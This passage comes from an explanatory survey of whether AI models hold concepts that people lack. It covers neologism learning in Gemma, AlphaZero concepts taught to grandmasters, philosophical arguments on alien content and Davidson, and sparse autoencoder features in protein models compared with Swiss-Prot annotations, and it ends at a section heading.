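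Some of the other odd synonyms probably come from the method. The word for short answers started as a copy of "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "exact", "precise", "accurate", "identical" and "corresponding". The word for frequent use of "like" started as "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". In both cases Gemma seems to have described the starting word rather than what training added, though an "exact" answer may also be shorter for ordinary reasons. The researchers could check whether the starting word explains the synonyms by training each word several times from different starting words and keeping only the synonyms that recur.

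### What a plug-in score can settle

Researchers could use plug-in evaluation to test the unmatched features that autoencoders find. They could train a new word on texts that activate such a feature, then ask the model to describe what the word means. If the description had the same effect as the word, the concept would merely be unlisted, but if the word worked and every description failed, the concept might be unnamed.

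The results for familiar concepts show that both inferences need care. The new word for frequent use of "like" scored 103%, while its description scored 32%. Yet the concept is easy to describe, since the researchers created the training answers with the instruction to use "like" as much as possible. A description can therefore fail simply because the model is bad at describing.

A description can also score well and still be wrong. The one for wrong answers scored 127%, better than the word itself. It told the model to be confused or unhelpful, and often to reply with one random word or a string of characters, but the training answers were factually wrong replies. Another language model had scored only how incorrect the answers were, so gibberish could score well. To show that a description captures the concept, researchers would need to compare the answers in several respects.

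Hewitt and colleagues came closest to an unnamed concept when they introduced a word for answers that a Gemini model rates as more probable than a reference answer. The definition is clear, but a reader couldn't recognise such an answer by looking at it. Gemma succeeded 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% with five examples in the prompt.

The word's effect was partly to make answers shorter, since 63% of them were also short. To see whether it had any other effect, the researchers combined it with a word for answers containing more numbers. Only 4% of these answers were short, but 24% were more probable than the reference, compared with 10% when the word for numbers was used alone. The increase suggests that the new word did more than shorten answers. But the share of answers with extra numbers also fell, from 97% to 77%, and leaving out numbers may have made some answers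 more probable.

### Later work on neologisms

*Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) is the closest to a replication. It compares new words with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of extra parameters throughout a model. With the same data and settings, the new words controlled behaviour better, which supports the claim that a single embedding can hold a concept. When the researchers asked what a new word meant, the model sometimes replied with other words it had made up, which are even less informative than "lack".

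*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) applies the method to unwanted traits. The researchers teach a model a new word for such a trait, use the word as the model's standing instruction during further training, and remove the instruction before release. They teach the word with questions about the trait, whereas Hewitt and colleagues used only requests for a certain kind of answer. They also train the model to both read and write the word. This is closer to the shared language proposed in the position paper, but the word still names a trait that people had already identified.

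### Finding concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero was trained without human games, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath and others, 2022) found that many human chess concepts can be read from its network. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes the fullest attempt so far to find out what else the network contains.

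AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. From a given position, the search settles on one line of play and rejects others. Schut and colleagues assumed that some concept explains the choice, and that it corresponds to a direction *v* in the network's representations. They looked for a *v* that scores the chosen line higher than a rejected one at every step:

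minimise ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v* · *z<sub>t</sub>*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z<sub>t</sub>*⁻ for every step *t* ≤ *T*.

Here *z<sub>t</sub>*⁺ is the representation of the position after *t* steps of the chosen line, *z<sub>t</sub>*⁻ is its counterpart in the rejected line, and *T* is the length of the line. The norm ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in *v*, and keeping it small leaves most of them at zero. An all-zero *v* satisfies the printed conditions, so the working version must also have required some gap between the lines. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. The researchers also added rejected lines that branched off at later moves, which left fewer directions that fit by chance.

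Schut, Tomašev and colleagues first tried the method on concepts that people had already labelled. Their earlier preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), reports how often the conditions held in positions they had not used to find the concepts. In one late layer, the conditions held about 99% of the time for the presence of particular pieces, 92% for strategic themes, and 76% for concepts taken from Stockfish, another chess program.

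To look for new concepts, researchers used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They took 3,974 such positions from 1,308 games and searched for a concept in each, according to Schut's doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (2025).

### Filtering for teachability and novelty

Many of the resulting directions fitted only one position or stood for something people already knew. Schut and colleagues therefore required each concept to be teachable to another program. For each concept, they collected *prototypes*, other positions where the same *v* favoured AlphaZero's chosen line. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the best moves in these positions. The researchers trained it on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6% of the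 concepts.

As a control, some students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Students that trained on a concept's prototypes improved more than the control group on that concept, but also on random positions. The prototypes may therefore have been good chess lessons in general, as well as examples of a particular concept.

To test for novelty, the researchers took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. They passed both sets through AlphaZero's network and counted the independent directions each set's representations covered. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and human games covered 7,857. In another, the counts were 6,771 and 6,544. The raw positions showed no such difference (728 and 730).

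They then tried to rebuild each concept's direction from the main directions in each set. With *u<sub>i</sub><sup>h</sup>* for the human directions and *u<sub>i</sub><sup>a</sup>* for AlphaZero's, the novelty score is

min<sub>β</sub> ‖*v* − Σβ<sub>*i*</sub>*u<sub>i</sub><sup>h</sup>*‖² − min<sub>γ</sub> ‖*v* − Σγ<sub>*i*</sub>*u<sub>i</sub><sup>a</sup>*‖².

Each term is the error left after the best possible reconstruction, and both sums use the same number of directions. A positive score means that the concept can be reconstructed with less error using directions from AlphaZero's games. A concept passed only if its score was positive for every number of directions tried. This requirement removed 27.1% of the concepts that had survived the teaching test.

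The score is only a rough guide to what people know. The researchers found the concepts in AlphaZero's own games, which biases the score in favor of directions from those games. The human sample also contains only positions that people reached, and a player may understand an idea without reaching a position that calls for it. A useful control would be to find concepts in one set of human games and score them against another. If many of those also scored as "novel", the filter would be detecting differences between collections of games.

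### Teaching four grandmasters

The researchers then tried to teach the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, whom the preprint names as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each studied three or four concepts, with no overlap between players. They first attempted about four puzzles per concept, then saw AlphaZero's solutions, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The researchers gave no names or descriptions for the concepts, so the players had to learn from examples alone.

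| Grandmaster | Before study | After study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| **Total** | **13 of 52 (25%)** | **24 of 51 (47%)** |

All four players improved. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, but their standard error of 0.12 looks too small. Eight rises, three ties and two falls that add up to 11 extra puzzles can't produce a standard error much below 0.3, however the gains are distributed. The average gain would then be less than three times its standard error, so chance is not as unlikely an explanation as the reported figure implies. If we ignore the size of the changes and assume that rises and falls were equally likely, ten changes would split at least as unevenly as eight to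 two about 11% of the time. The results favour real learning, but not overwhelmingly.

The study also had no control group, and Schut acknowledges in the thesis that the researchers did not test the grandmasters on a concept they had not studied. The players could have improved by learning to look for the kind of move a chess engine would choose. Schut reasonably replies that top players already work with engines constantly, so they should have had little of this left to learn. They could still have gained a little from realising after the first round that these puzzles had unnatural-looking answers. The players also solved different puzzles before and after studying. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two rounds at random, but with about four per concept in each round, the second set could have been slightly easier by chance, which could account for some of the gain.

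A better experiment would test each player on two concepts, teach only one, and then test both again. General learning should raise both scores, while learning the taught concept should raise only the score for that concept.

The 2025 journal version is more cautious than the 2023 preprint. The preprint gave only percentages, while the journal version gives the number of puzzles solved and the results by concept. It calls the study a proof of concept and adds a warning that the exercise may have primed players to look for counterintuitive moves. It still gives the fourth grandmaster's gain as 6 percentage points, but going from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15 is a gain of about 9 points.

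### What the grandmasters may have learned

It is hard to describe what was new in these concepts. In a puzzle for one of them, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further, to provoke a pawn attack, and then moved it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move had weakened the defence of Black's king, so White could later sacrifice the queen and still come out ahead. Without that weakness, the sacrifice would lose. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero advanced a pawn in front of its own king to gain space, a plan the grandmaster called "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles before study and two of the four new ones afterwards.

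Chess players already know about provoking pawn weaknesses and sacrificing queens. Schut and colleagues think AlphaZero is new in how it combines such ideas and when it uses them. They describe the concept as using tactical threats against an opponent's weaknesses to improve one's own position and restrict the opponent's. They admit that this description may be incomplete and that it isn't obvious what the puzzles have in common.

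To relate the new concepts to known ones, the researchers drew a graph that linked concepts likely to appear in the same positions. The graph linked this concept to "space" and "recapture". But Schut reports that the graph contained 29% of all possible links, so a reader can learn fairly little from a link to a familiar concept.

If the puzzles share a single idea, that idea is a good candidate for an unnamed concept, because a person seems to have learned it from examples without a word or an adequate description. The puzzles might instead contain a mixture of strong, unusual moves that happen to score highly along one direction. Researchers could test this by showing a grandmaster who trained on the puzzles new positions from several of AlphaZero's concepts, with the solutions, and asking which belong together. A player who had learned the concept should be able to pick out its positions,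 even if they couldn't say what the positions share.

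## Whether a concept could be beyond human expression

Grandmasters seem able to learn AlphaZero's concepts from examples, even though those concepts may be unnamed. An inexpressible concept is one that no teaching or explanation could convey. Philosophers debated whether such concepts are possible long before language models existed, and several have now applied the debate to AI.

### Alien content

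In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever argue that AI systems could represent things that human languages cannot express. The *content* of a word, sentence or internal state is what it represents. Content is *alien* if people have no matching content of their own.

In their main example, people in a community are dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather data, crime reports and traffic records, and finds a crucial factor. It points to instances of the factor: some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor might be an undetected disease, which would only need a name. Or it might cut across categories such as "disease" and "violence", and people would struggle to work out even what kind of thing to look for.

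This factor still sorts things into those that have it and those that don't, and Cappelen and Dever accept that people might learn it from examples, in which case it would be an unnamed concept. In their second, more extreme example, an AI system that makes maps is free to redesign its methods, and it gradually gives up ordinary geometry and mixes spatial, temporal and political relations in a single layout. Such a map might contain nothing that works like a noun or a predicate (an expression such as "is red" that is true of some things and false of others). They think people could end up unable to understand the maps.

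Output that looks familiar may not have familiar content. Cappelen and Dever point out that the English sentences produced by OpenAI's GPT-3, if they meant anything, might have expressed something an English speaker would not mean by them, such as constraints on probabilities. They call their work exploratory and offer these cases as possibilities.

### Alien metasemantics

*Metasemantics* is the study of what makes words and internal states mean what they do. On one theory, a speaker's words get their meaning from what the speaker intends to communicate. On another, "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because a chain of earlier uses leads back to him. Cappelen and Dever argue that these theories depend on facts about human beings that could have been different. An AI system may have no intentions, perceptions or actions. If its outputs mean anything, something else may have to explain why, and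 the system would then have an alien metasemantics. For example, GPT-3 learned from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. The meaning of its output "snow is white" may have depended partly on how the archive's software extracts and stores text.

A system's representations could have exactly the same meanings as human concepts even if they got those meanings in a way that no human concept does.

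There has to be some limit on what can give something meaning, or anything could mean anything. Cappelen and Dever imagine someone who insists that a pet rock is saying that it's snowing, because rocks get their meaning from the position of their quartz crystals. They explain the mistake by comparing meaning to a recession. In an economy without money, a collapse in barter could be a recession, but a general need for haircuts could not, because it has nothing to do with economic growth. Similarly, a proposed source of meaning must serve the purposes we use meaning for, such as explaining what a system does and allowing people to assess it.

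By this standard, an autoencoder feature needs more than stability to count as a representation. A feature that reappears in every training run but plays no part in what the model does would, like the quartz, not qualify.

### Eklund's narrower sense of "alien"

Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, agrees that alien languages are possible but requires more for a language to count as alien. He compares concepts like the lifespan factor to "grue", a word invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is grue if it is green and observed before a certain future date, or blue and not observed before then. The concept is odd, and people might be unable to learn some concepts of this kind, but "grue" is still a predicate and works in a sentence just as "green" does. Eklund reserves "alien" for languages with a different structure, such as one whose sentences contain no names or predicates,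 or one whose descriptive statements are neither true nor false.

Many languages that look alien fail this test. Eklund's *The metaphysics of talking to aliens* gives the example of a language invented by the writer Jorge Luis Borges, which has no noun for the moon but has a verb meaning "to moon". That language still relies on verbs. In a language whose sentences were pairs of names, "Socrates Plato" could mean, by convention, that the two names refer to the same person.

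The difference between the two definitions matters for interpretability research. A cluster or an autoencoder feature picks out some inputs and not others, as a predicate does. These methods could therefore find a concept as odd as "grue", or much odder, but on Eklund's definition no single feature could be evidence of an alien language. It is also unclear what would count as evidence. Mahant (2025), reviewing Eklund's book *Alien Structure*, points out that if strange-looking sentences can have ordinary content, then ordinary English sentences might have alien content. To detect alien content, researchers would need a theory of how sentences are connected to what they represent.

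Eklund also doubts that AI is needed to show that existing metasemantic theories are too narrow. Swampman, an imaginary exact copy of a person that comes into existence by chance, already challenges theories that say thoughts require an evolutionary history, because it seems to have thoughts. But Eklund considers AI the better example of alien content, because Swampman's mind has the same structure as a human one. On a view associated with Noam Chomsky, people learn language partly through inborn structures specific to language, whereas deep learning uses general methods. If so, a model's sentences might lack the structure of the English sentences they resemble. Eklund calls this speculation and accepts that a general learner could pick up the structure of English. He sees less reason to expect human structure in a language that an AI system developed for itself.

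His case for alien languages in general rests on asking "why not?" and rejecting the arguments that they are impossible. The best known of these arguments is about fifty years old.

### Davidson's argument

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) argued against the idea that different cultures or scientific eras could have systems of concepts too different to translate into each other.

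1. Two groups have different conceptual schemes only if people cannot translate between their languages.
2. To say that a group has an untranslatable language, we need a way to recognise it as a language without translating it.
3. We might say that a language is something that organises the world or experience. But a person can only organise something that has parts, as one arranges the shoes and shirts in a closet. If we can identify the parts that the alien language organises, it must have categories much like ours.
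4. We might instead say that a language is something that fits experience. But to fit all possible evidence is just to be true. An alien scheme would then be "largely true but not translatable".
5. We do not understand truth in another language independently of translation. The logician Alfred Tarski required a theory of truth to give, for every sentence *s*, a statement of the form "*s* is true if and only if *p*", where *p* is *s* itself or its translation into our language.
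6. We therefore cannot make sense of a language that is wholly untranslatable.
7. Partial failures of translation do not help. To interpret people at all, we have to assume that they are right about most things. When a difference remains, no evidence can force us to blame their concepts rather than their beliefs.
8. We could therefore never be in a position to judge that someone's concepts were radically different from ours.

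Davidson illustrates step 7 with the ketch and the yawl, two similar types of sailing boat. A friend with good eyesight looks at a ketch and calls it a "yawl". The friend may have mistaken the boat for a yawl, or may use the word differently than we do. We choose the interpretation that makes better sense of everything else the friend says.

Davidson's argument is a weaker objection to inexpressible concepts than it appears, because he accepts that one language can have predicates that match nothing in another, as long as the two have enough in common for people to notice the gap. A language model that used mostly familiar concepts and a few that nobody could express would be such a case.

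Denson, in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, uses Davidson's argument against M. Beatrice Fazi's bolder proposal that a language model builds its own self-contained world. Denson points out that people can recognise a model's false statements only because they take most of its output to be about the same things they talk about. That is a good reason to doubt that a wholly alien system of meaning lies behind a model's English, but it doesn't rule out isolated concepts that people cannot express.

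### Replies to Davidson

Cappelen and Dever reply that an attempt at translation can fail. People might see that a system sorts objects intelligently, yet find that none of their own categories match its sorting. They also argue that Davidson's method may not apply to AI, because it starts from the sentences that a speaker believes. If an AI system has no beliefs, the method cannot be used on it, but we cannot infer from this whether the system represents anything.

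The point about beliefs is the stronger of the two, and interpretability research supports it. Davidson's interpreter can observe only speech and behaviour. A researcher can also measure a model's internal activity, change it and observe the results. The researcher can therefore find evidence, without translating anything, that the model uses a distinction. Davidson could answer that a distinction nobody can interpret is not a concept, but that would be a dispute about the word "concept", and the distinction would still affect what the model does.

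McGinn, in *On the Concept of a Conceptual Scheme*, accepts that people cannot even form the idea of an alien conceptual scheme, but says such schemes might exist anyway. This is a fair reply to Davidson, whose conclusion is about what people could judge. But if McGinn is right, nobody could ever recognise such a scheme, so his reply is little help to someone looking for evidence of one.

Davidson also considers whether people could reach an alien language through an intermediary. Suppose English speakers can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating Plutonian and not doing something else. The same question arises when one language model explains another model's features. If people cannot check the explanation, its fluency is no evidence that it is correct.

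### Whether naming a concept amounts to grasping it

It seems that people could easily express any concept a machine has by making up a word for it. Cappelen and Dever give the example "gloobish", defined as having whatever feature an AI system picks out when its red light flashes. If making up a word were enough to express a concept, no concept could be inexpressible.

Cappelen and Dever think that defining "gloobish" as "whatever the machine means" achieves very little. Someone who knows no Greek could define "iliadic" as whatever the opening words of the *Iliad* mean and use it in English sentences, but they would understand no more than if they had quoted the Greek. People want "gloobish" to have the same meaning as the machine's term, rather than to mean "whatever the machine means". People can sometimes borrow a meaning by deferring to someone who knows more, but Cappelen and Dever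 are unsure whether anyone can defer in this way to a machine that may not know anything.

Eklund objected that a made-up word might refer to the same thing as an alien word but would not represent it in the same way. In *How to Speak an Alien Language*, Richardson (2026) replies that people could also stipulate that the made-up word has the same logical form as the alien one, or at least preserves whatever part of that form matters. Richardson admits this may be impossible in practice and claims only that nothing rules it out in principle.

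Yet Richardson agrees that people might lack the mental abilities to understand an alien language *directly*, which means having the thought itself on hearing an utterance. They could still understand it *indirectly*, by knowing what each utterance means.

Interpretability researchers already use names for things they don't fully understand. Every feature in an autoencoder's dictionary has a number, and a researcher can truthfully report that feature 5,012 was active on a passage without knowing what that passage has in common with others that activate it. Neologism learning can similarly give people a word that controls a model even if they don't know exactly what the word means to the model.

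An adequate expression must therefore do more than label a concept. It should help people judge new cases or explain why the cases belong together, though not necessarily at a glance. People usually can't tell by looking whether a 300-digit number is prime, but they understand "prime" because they know the definition.

### Locating a representation without interpreting it

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, published in September, propose a way to search for concepts that humans lack. They write *M* for all the distinctions that a model represents and uses, and *H* for those that people can adequately relate to their own concepts. What remains is

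*X* = *M* \ *H*,

that is, everything in *M* that is not in *H*. They call the members of *X* "xeno-representations".

The main contribution of Pierucci and colleagues is to separate *identification* from *interpretation*. Researchers have identified a representation when they can say where it is in the model, detect when it is active, and change it with repeatable effects. They have interpreted it when they can say what distinction it encodes. Researchers can identify a representation without interpreting it, and Pierucci and colleagues argue that they should sometimes stop trying to do both at once.

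They also suggest that interpretability researchers keep finding familiar concepts partly because those are what they look for. Researchers often start with a concept such as "refusal" and search for it in the model. Clustering and autoencoders don't require a concept chosen in advance, but researchers still tend to judge the results by whether people can label them, as Dalvi and colleagues did with BERT's clusters.

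The definition of *X* does not distinguish between concepts that people lack and concepts that they could never have. Pierucci and colleagues hope that researchers will eventually understand some xeno-representations, which would make those unnamed rather than inexpressible. Many of their examples also seem easy to begin describing. One is a feature that tracks a joint relation between clause depth, position in the text, punctuation and length. Grammar has no term for this, but listing the four quantities already partly describes it. Another would respond to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music and an exception that changes how a legal rule applies. They say that "expectation violation" describes this only imperfectly, but a teacher could start from that description. All these examples are hypothetical, and Pierucci and colleagues report no experiments of their own.

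### The counting argument

To show that there is room for such concepts, Pierucci and colleagues compare the number of possible distinctions with the number of possible descriptions. Let *Z* be the set of internal states that a model could be in at some point in its calculation. Any subset of *Z* counts as a property, because it divides the states into those inside and those outside. A description is a finite string of symbols, and a patient person could put all such strings in a numbered list. If *Z* is infinite, a theorem of Georg Cantor's shows that nobody could do the same for its subsets. With *D* for the properties that have a finite description and *P*(*Z*) for all the subsets of *Z*,

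|*D*| ≤ |ℕ| < |*P*(*Z*)|,

where |ℕ| is the size of the set of whole numbers. Some properties therefore have no finite description.

Real computers have a finite number of states. If a computer has *N* states, there are 2<sup>*N*</sup> possible properties of those states, and a person could in principle describe each property by listing the states that have it. Most of these lists would be far too long to use, so the limit on expressing a real model's concepts is the length of their descriptions.

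The argument is mathematically correct, but it applies to almost anything. Ten light switches have 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 settings. Each set of settings defines a property, so there are 2<sup>1,024</sup> properties, or about 1.8 × 10<sup>308</sup>. An alphabet of 30 characters gives about 2.7 × 10<sup>295</sup> strings of up to 200 characters. Even if every string described a different property, the strings would describe fewer than one in six trillion of the properties. That doesn't mean light switches have concepts beyond human expression. The argument also applies to brains, so it gives no reason to think that machines differ from people in this respect.

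Pierucci and colleagues say that most of these properties are arbitrary divisions that no model uses, and that whether trained models use any distinctions beyond human concepts is an empirical question. They also cite theorems showing that neural networks can approximate a very wide range of functions, whether or not people can understand them. These theorems, too, concern what a network could do, not what training leads it to do.

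Using the argument to support a search raises a further problem. In the argument's framework, "states in which the refusal direction exceeds threshold *t*" is a finite description. By that standard, any representation that researchers locate also has one, namely the procedure for locating it. The properties that Cantor's theorem shows to be beyond finite description are therefore exactly the ones that no experiment could find. An inexpressible concept would lack an explanation that people could understand, and counting strings of symbols cannot show whether such an explanation exists.

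### The proposed experiments

The experiments that Pierucci and colleagues outline don't depend on the counting argument. Researchers would first look for structures that recur across prompts and data sets, without asking what they mean. They would then change a structure's activity, *Z*<sub>ξ</sub>, by some amount δ and check whether this changes an outcome *Y*, such as the model's choice of words:

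*P*(*Y* | do(*Z*<sub>ξ</sub> = *z* + δ)) ≠ *P*(*Y* | do(*Z*<sub>ξ</sub> = *z*)).

Here "do" means that the researchers set the activity themselves instead of waiting for it to occur. They would compare the result with the effect of random changes of the same size, because any large disturbance can alter a model's output. They would also fix the procedure in advance and test it on new data. To weigh the results *D*, they could calculate a Bayes factor,

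*BF*<sub>10</sub> = *P*(*D* | *H*<sub>1</sub>) / *P*(*D* | *H*<sub>0</sub>),

where *H*<sub>1</sub> includes an effect specific to this structure and *H*<sub>0</sub> includes only general disturbance and differences in context. A value well above 1 favours a specific effect. Researchers would also map which other representations lie close to the structure, and would try to interpret it only after that. A good candidate would be stable and have clear effects, while attempts to label it gave weak or inconsistent results.

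These tests would rule out many artifacts of the extraction method and features that the model doesn't use. The failure to find a label is weaker evidence, because the structure might be a mixture of ordinary features, the person or model writing the labels might be bad at it, or the concept might be unnamed but teachable. A label can also describe what activates a structure and miss what it does, as happened with the "John" neuron. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that a representation with clear effects may later turn out to have an ordinary meaning.

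### What would count as evidence

Researchers can show that a particular feature is not inexpressible by writing a single explanation that lets other people predict when it will be active, or by teaching people from examples to recognise new cases. The general claim that some concepts are beyond human expression would become less plausible if the share of stable, influential features that nobody can explain kept falling as methods improved. Cammarata's estimate that few neuron poles remain unexplained is some evidence of this kind, at least for single neurons.

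Evidence that a concept is beyond human expression can accumulate but never be conclusive, because a better teacher might always succeed where others have failed. The proposal by Pierucci and colleagues could be extended with a teaching experiment. People would practise on thousands of examples of a stable, influential feature and receive feedback on every answer. It would be striking if they still did no better than chance but could learn other features that were equally rare and complex. Researchers would also need to train a second model on the same examples. If that model learned to recognise the feature, the examples must have contained enough information, and the difficulty would lie with the human learners.

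Even then, people might be able to understand the concept from a definition without being able to recognise examples of it, just as they can understand what a prime is but can't recognise a large one on sight. Researchers would therefore also have to look for a written explanation, with help from the best available models. If an explanation in English let another model predict when the feature is active but was too long for anyone to follow, the concept would still be expressible, and the obstacle would be human memory.

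## Unlisted concepts in biology, where later evidence can decide

Experiments can sometimes show that an unlisted concept is real, although nobody can prove that a concept is inexpressible. Biology has some of the clearest cases. Protein models respond to patterns that reference databases don't record, and biologists can test in the laboratory whether a pattern matters to the protein.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds, so biologists can write it as a string of letters. A protein language model learns from millions of these strings by predicting hidden letters, much as BERT learned from sentences. Meta's ESM-2 models learned from the strings alone, without any description of what the proteins do.

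### Swiss-Prot and the Gene Ontology

Swiss-Prot is the part of the UniProt protein database that experts curate by hand. Its annotations range from single amino acids that take part in a reaction to whole domains (Parsan, Yang and Yang, 2025, *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*). A *domain* is a section of a protein, often hundreds of amino acids long, that forms a unit of structure or function. A *motif* is a much shorter pattern.

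The Gene Ontology is more like WordNet. It has separate hierarchies for what a gene's product does at the molecular level, where in the cell it does it, and which larger processes it contributes to. *GO functional similarity clustering depends on similarity measure, clustering method* (Liu and Thomas, 2019) describes two of the links between terms, "is a" and "part of". Curators attach the terms to genes and record the evidence for each annotation, which may be an experiment or a computational inference.

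Databases like these can be incomplete in two ways. They have a *missing fact* when the vocabulary includes the right term but nobody has attached it to a particular protein, and a *missing category* when the vocabulary has no term for the concept. For example, WordNet doesn't link "sea animal" to dolphins, which is a missing fact, and it has no entries for separate jackal species, which are missing categories.

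Missing facts are common in biology. Liu and Thomas compared human genes with well-studied counterparts in yeast and mice, and found that the human genes had far fewer experimental annotations, especially for processes that involve the whole organism. They call this a very rough estimate and think it probably understates the gap, because even well-studied genes have functions that nobody has found yet.

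### Features of a protein model

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the six layers of a small ESM-2 model. Each layer represents an amino acid with 320 numbers, which the autoencoders turn into 10,240 features. Simon and Zou compared where each feature was active in 50,000 proteins with Swiss-Prot's annotations for 433 concepts. They looked for matches in half of the proteins and kept only those that held up in the other half.

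Up to 2,548 features in a layer matched a concept, and these covered up to 143 of the 433 concepts. At most 46 of the model's own neurons in a layer matched a concept, and they covered up to 15 concepts. The autoencoder has 32 times as many features as the layer has neurons, so the difference is smaller when measured as a share, with at most 25% of features and 14% of neurons matching a concept.

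Most features therefore had no label. In the 2024 preprint, which *Nature Methods* later published, the labelled share was less than 20% across layers. This is presumably an average, since the best layer reached 25%.

Many of the unlabelled features may track something biologists know well. Simon and Zou left some Swiss-Prot categories out of the comparison, including regions that cross a cell membrane and regions that bind DNA. They also dropped concepts that were too rare in their sample. Some features respond to a single kind of amino acid, such as glycine, which has a name but was not among the 433 concepts. Other features may be unstable products of the autoencoder.

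Most features were also unlabelled in a larger model. Parsan and colleagues applied the same kind of test to a version of ESM-2 with three billion parameters. Its features matched 233 of 476 Swiss-Prot concepts, compared with 72 or 95 for the small model, depending on the type of autoencoder. But the dictionary had 20,480 features and at most 2,677 feature-concept matches, so no more than about 13% of the features had a label.

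As a control, Simon and Zou shuffled the small model's weights, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained new autoencoders on the shuffled model. None of the new features matched a Swiss-Prot concept, although hundreds matched single amino acids. This is good evidence that the original matches reflect what ESM-2 learned about proteins. The control does not provide the same evidence for the unlabelled features, because a shuffled model also produces many features without a Swiss-Prot label.

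### Two positions in a long domain

The number of matches also depends on how the researchers count. *Precision* is the share of a feature's activity that falls on amino acids with the label. *Recall* is the share of the labelled material that the feature finds. The researchers combined them into a single score, F1, which is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

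A feature needed a score above 0.5 to count as a match.

One feature was active at just two positions in the domain of tyrosine recombinases, enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. It was never active outside that domain in the test proteins, so its precision was 1.0. But Swiss-Prot labels the whole domain, which is hundreds of amino acids long. The feature was active on only about two in every 180 labeled amino acids, a recall of 0.011, which gives an F1 of 0.022. By that score the feature would fail badly, even though it had picked out the right domain every time.

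Simon and Zou therefore counted recall by domain, treating a domain as found if the feature was active anywhere inside it. The feature was active in all 45 tyrosine recombinases in the test set, so its recall and F1 both rose to 1.0. The earlier score was low because the feature marks two important positions, while the label also covers everything around them.

This correction is reasonable, but it makes the test easier to pass. If a feature detects every domain, its F1 exceeds 0.5 whenever its precision is above one third. The feature can then be named after a concept even though almost two thirds of its activity falls outside that concept.

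Three features matched the concept "TBDR beta-barrel", a barrel-shaped structure in certain bacterial receptors. One scored 0.998 and responded almost only to those receptors. The other two scored lower, at 0.793 and 0.611, because they also responded to beta barrels in other proteins. If the lowest-scoring feature responded to every TBDR barrel, only 44% of its activity was on those barrels, and "beta barrel" would be a better name for it.

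### Features that pointed to missing annotations

A feature can also activate outside a label because the label is missing. One feature marks a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a motif found in a family of enzymes. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated this feature had the Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. In the remaining protein, the sequence around the marked position closely resembled the labelled motifs, and another database, InterPro, listed a Nudix motif for the protein. The label was almost certainly missing from Swiss-Prot.

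Simon and Zou found a similar gap for a domain called peptidase S1, which InterPro again confirmed. InterPro's agreement shows that other biologists had already recorded the facts missing from Swiss-Prot, but it isn't an experimental result, because InterPro works by recognising patterns in sequences.

A feature for bacterial glycosyltransferases, enzymes that transfer sugars, led to a less certain proposal. Most of the proteins that activated it had no annotated binding sites, but one had binding sites right next to the amino acids that the feature marked. Simon and Zou suggest that the other proteins bind the same molecules at the corresponding positions, but say this still needs validation.

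All three cases concern missing facts, since Swiss-Prot already had terms for the motif, the domain and the binding sites. Another feature comes closer to representing a missing category, because it responds to the hexapeptide beta helix, a repeating structure that has no Swiss-Prot annotation and occurs in proteins with quite different functions. Biologists already have a name for this structure, so the concept is unlisted rather than unnamed.

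### The open-world assumption

Suppose a model predicts that ten proteins have a certain function, and the database lists the function for six of them. A tester who treats the database as complete will report four false positives and a precision of 60%. If experiments later confirm two of the four, the true precision was 80%.

The tester made a *closed-world assumption*, that anything absent from the database is false. Under the *open-world assumption*, something absent from the database may be true or false. Škunca and Dessimoz (2015), in *Phylogenetic Profiling*, argue that the open-world assumption is the appropriate one for biological databases, because a gene can have several functions and curators may have recorded only some of them. They warn that counting every unlisted prediction as a false positive biases the score.

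The bias can also change which method looks best, because a method that finds true but unrecorded functions loses measured precision for each one, while a method that only reproduces the database's existing annotations is not penalized. Škunca and Dessimoz repeated their analysis on gene products with at least five annotations, where gaps should matter less, and their conclusions held.

This argument gives no reason to believe any particular unlisted prediction. Most guesses about what a protein does are wrong, and a poor model will also produce many predictions that no database contains. Someone has to check the apparent errors to find out how many are correct predictions.

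### Thirty-six apparent errors

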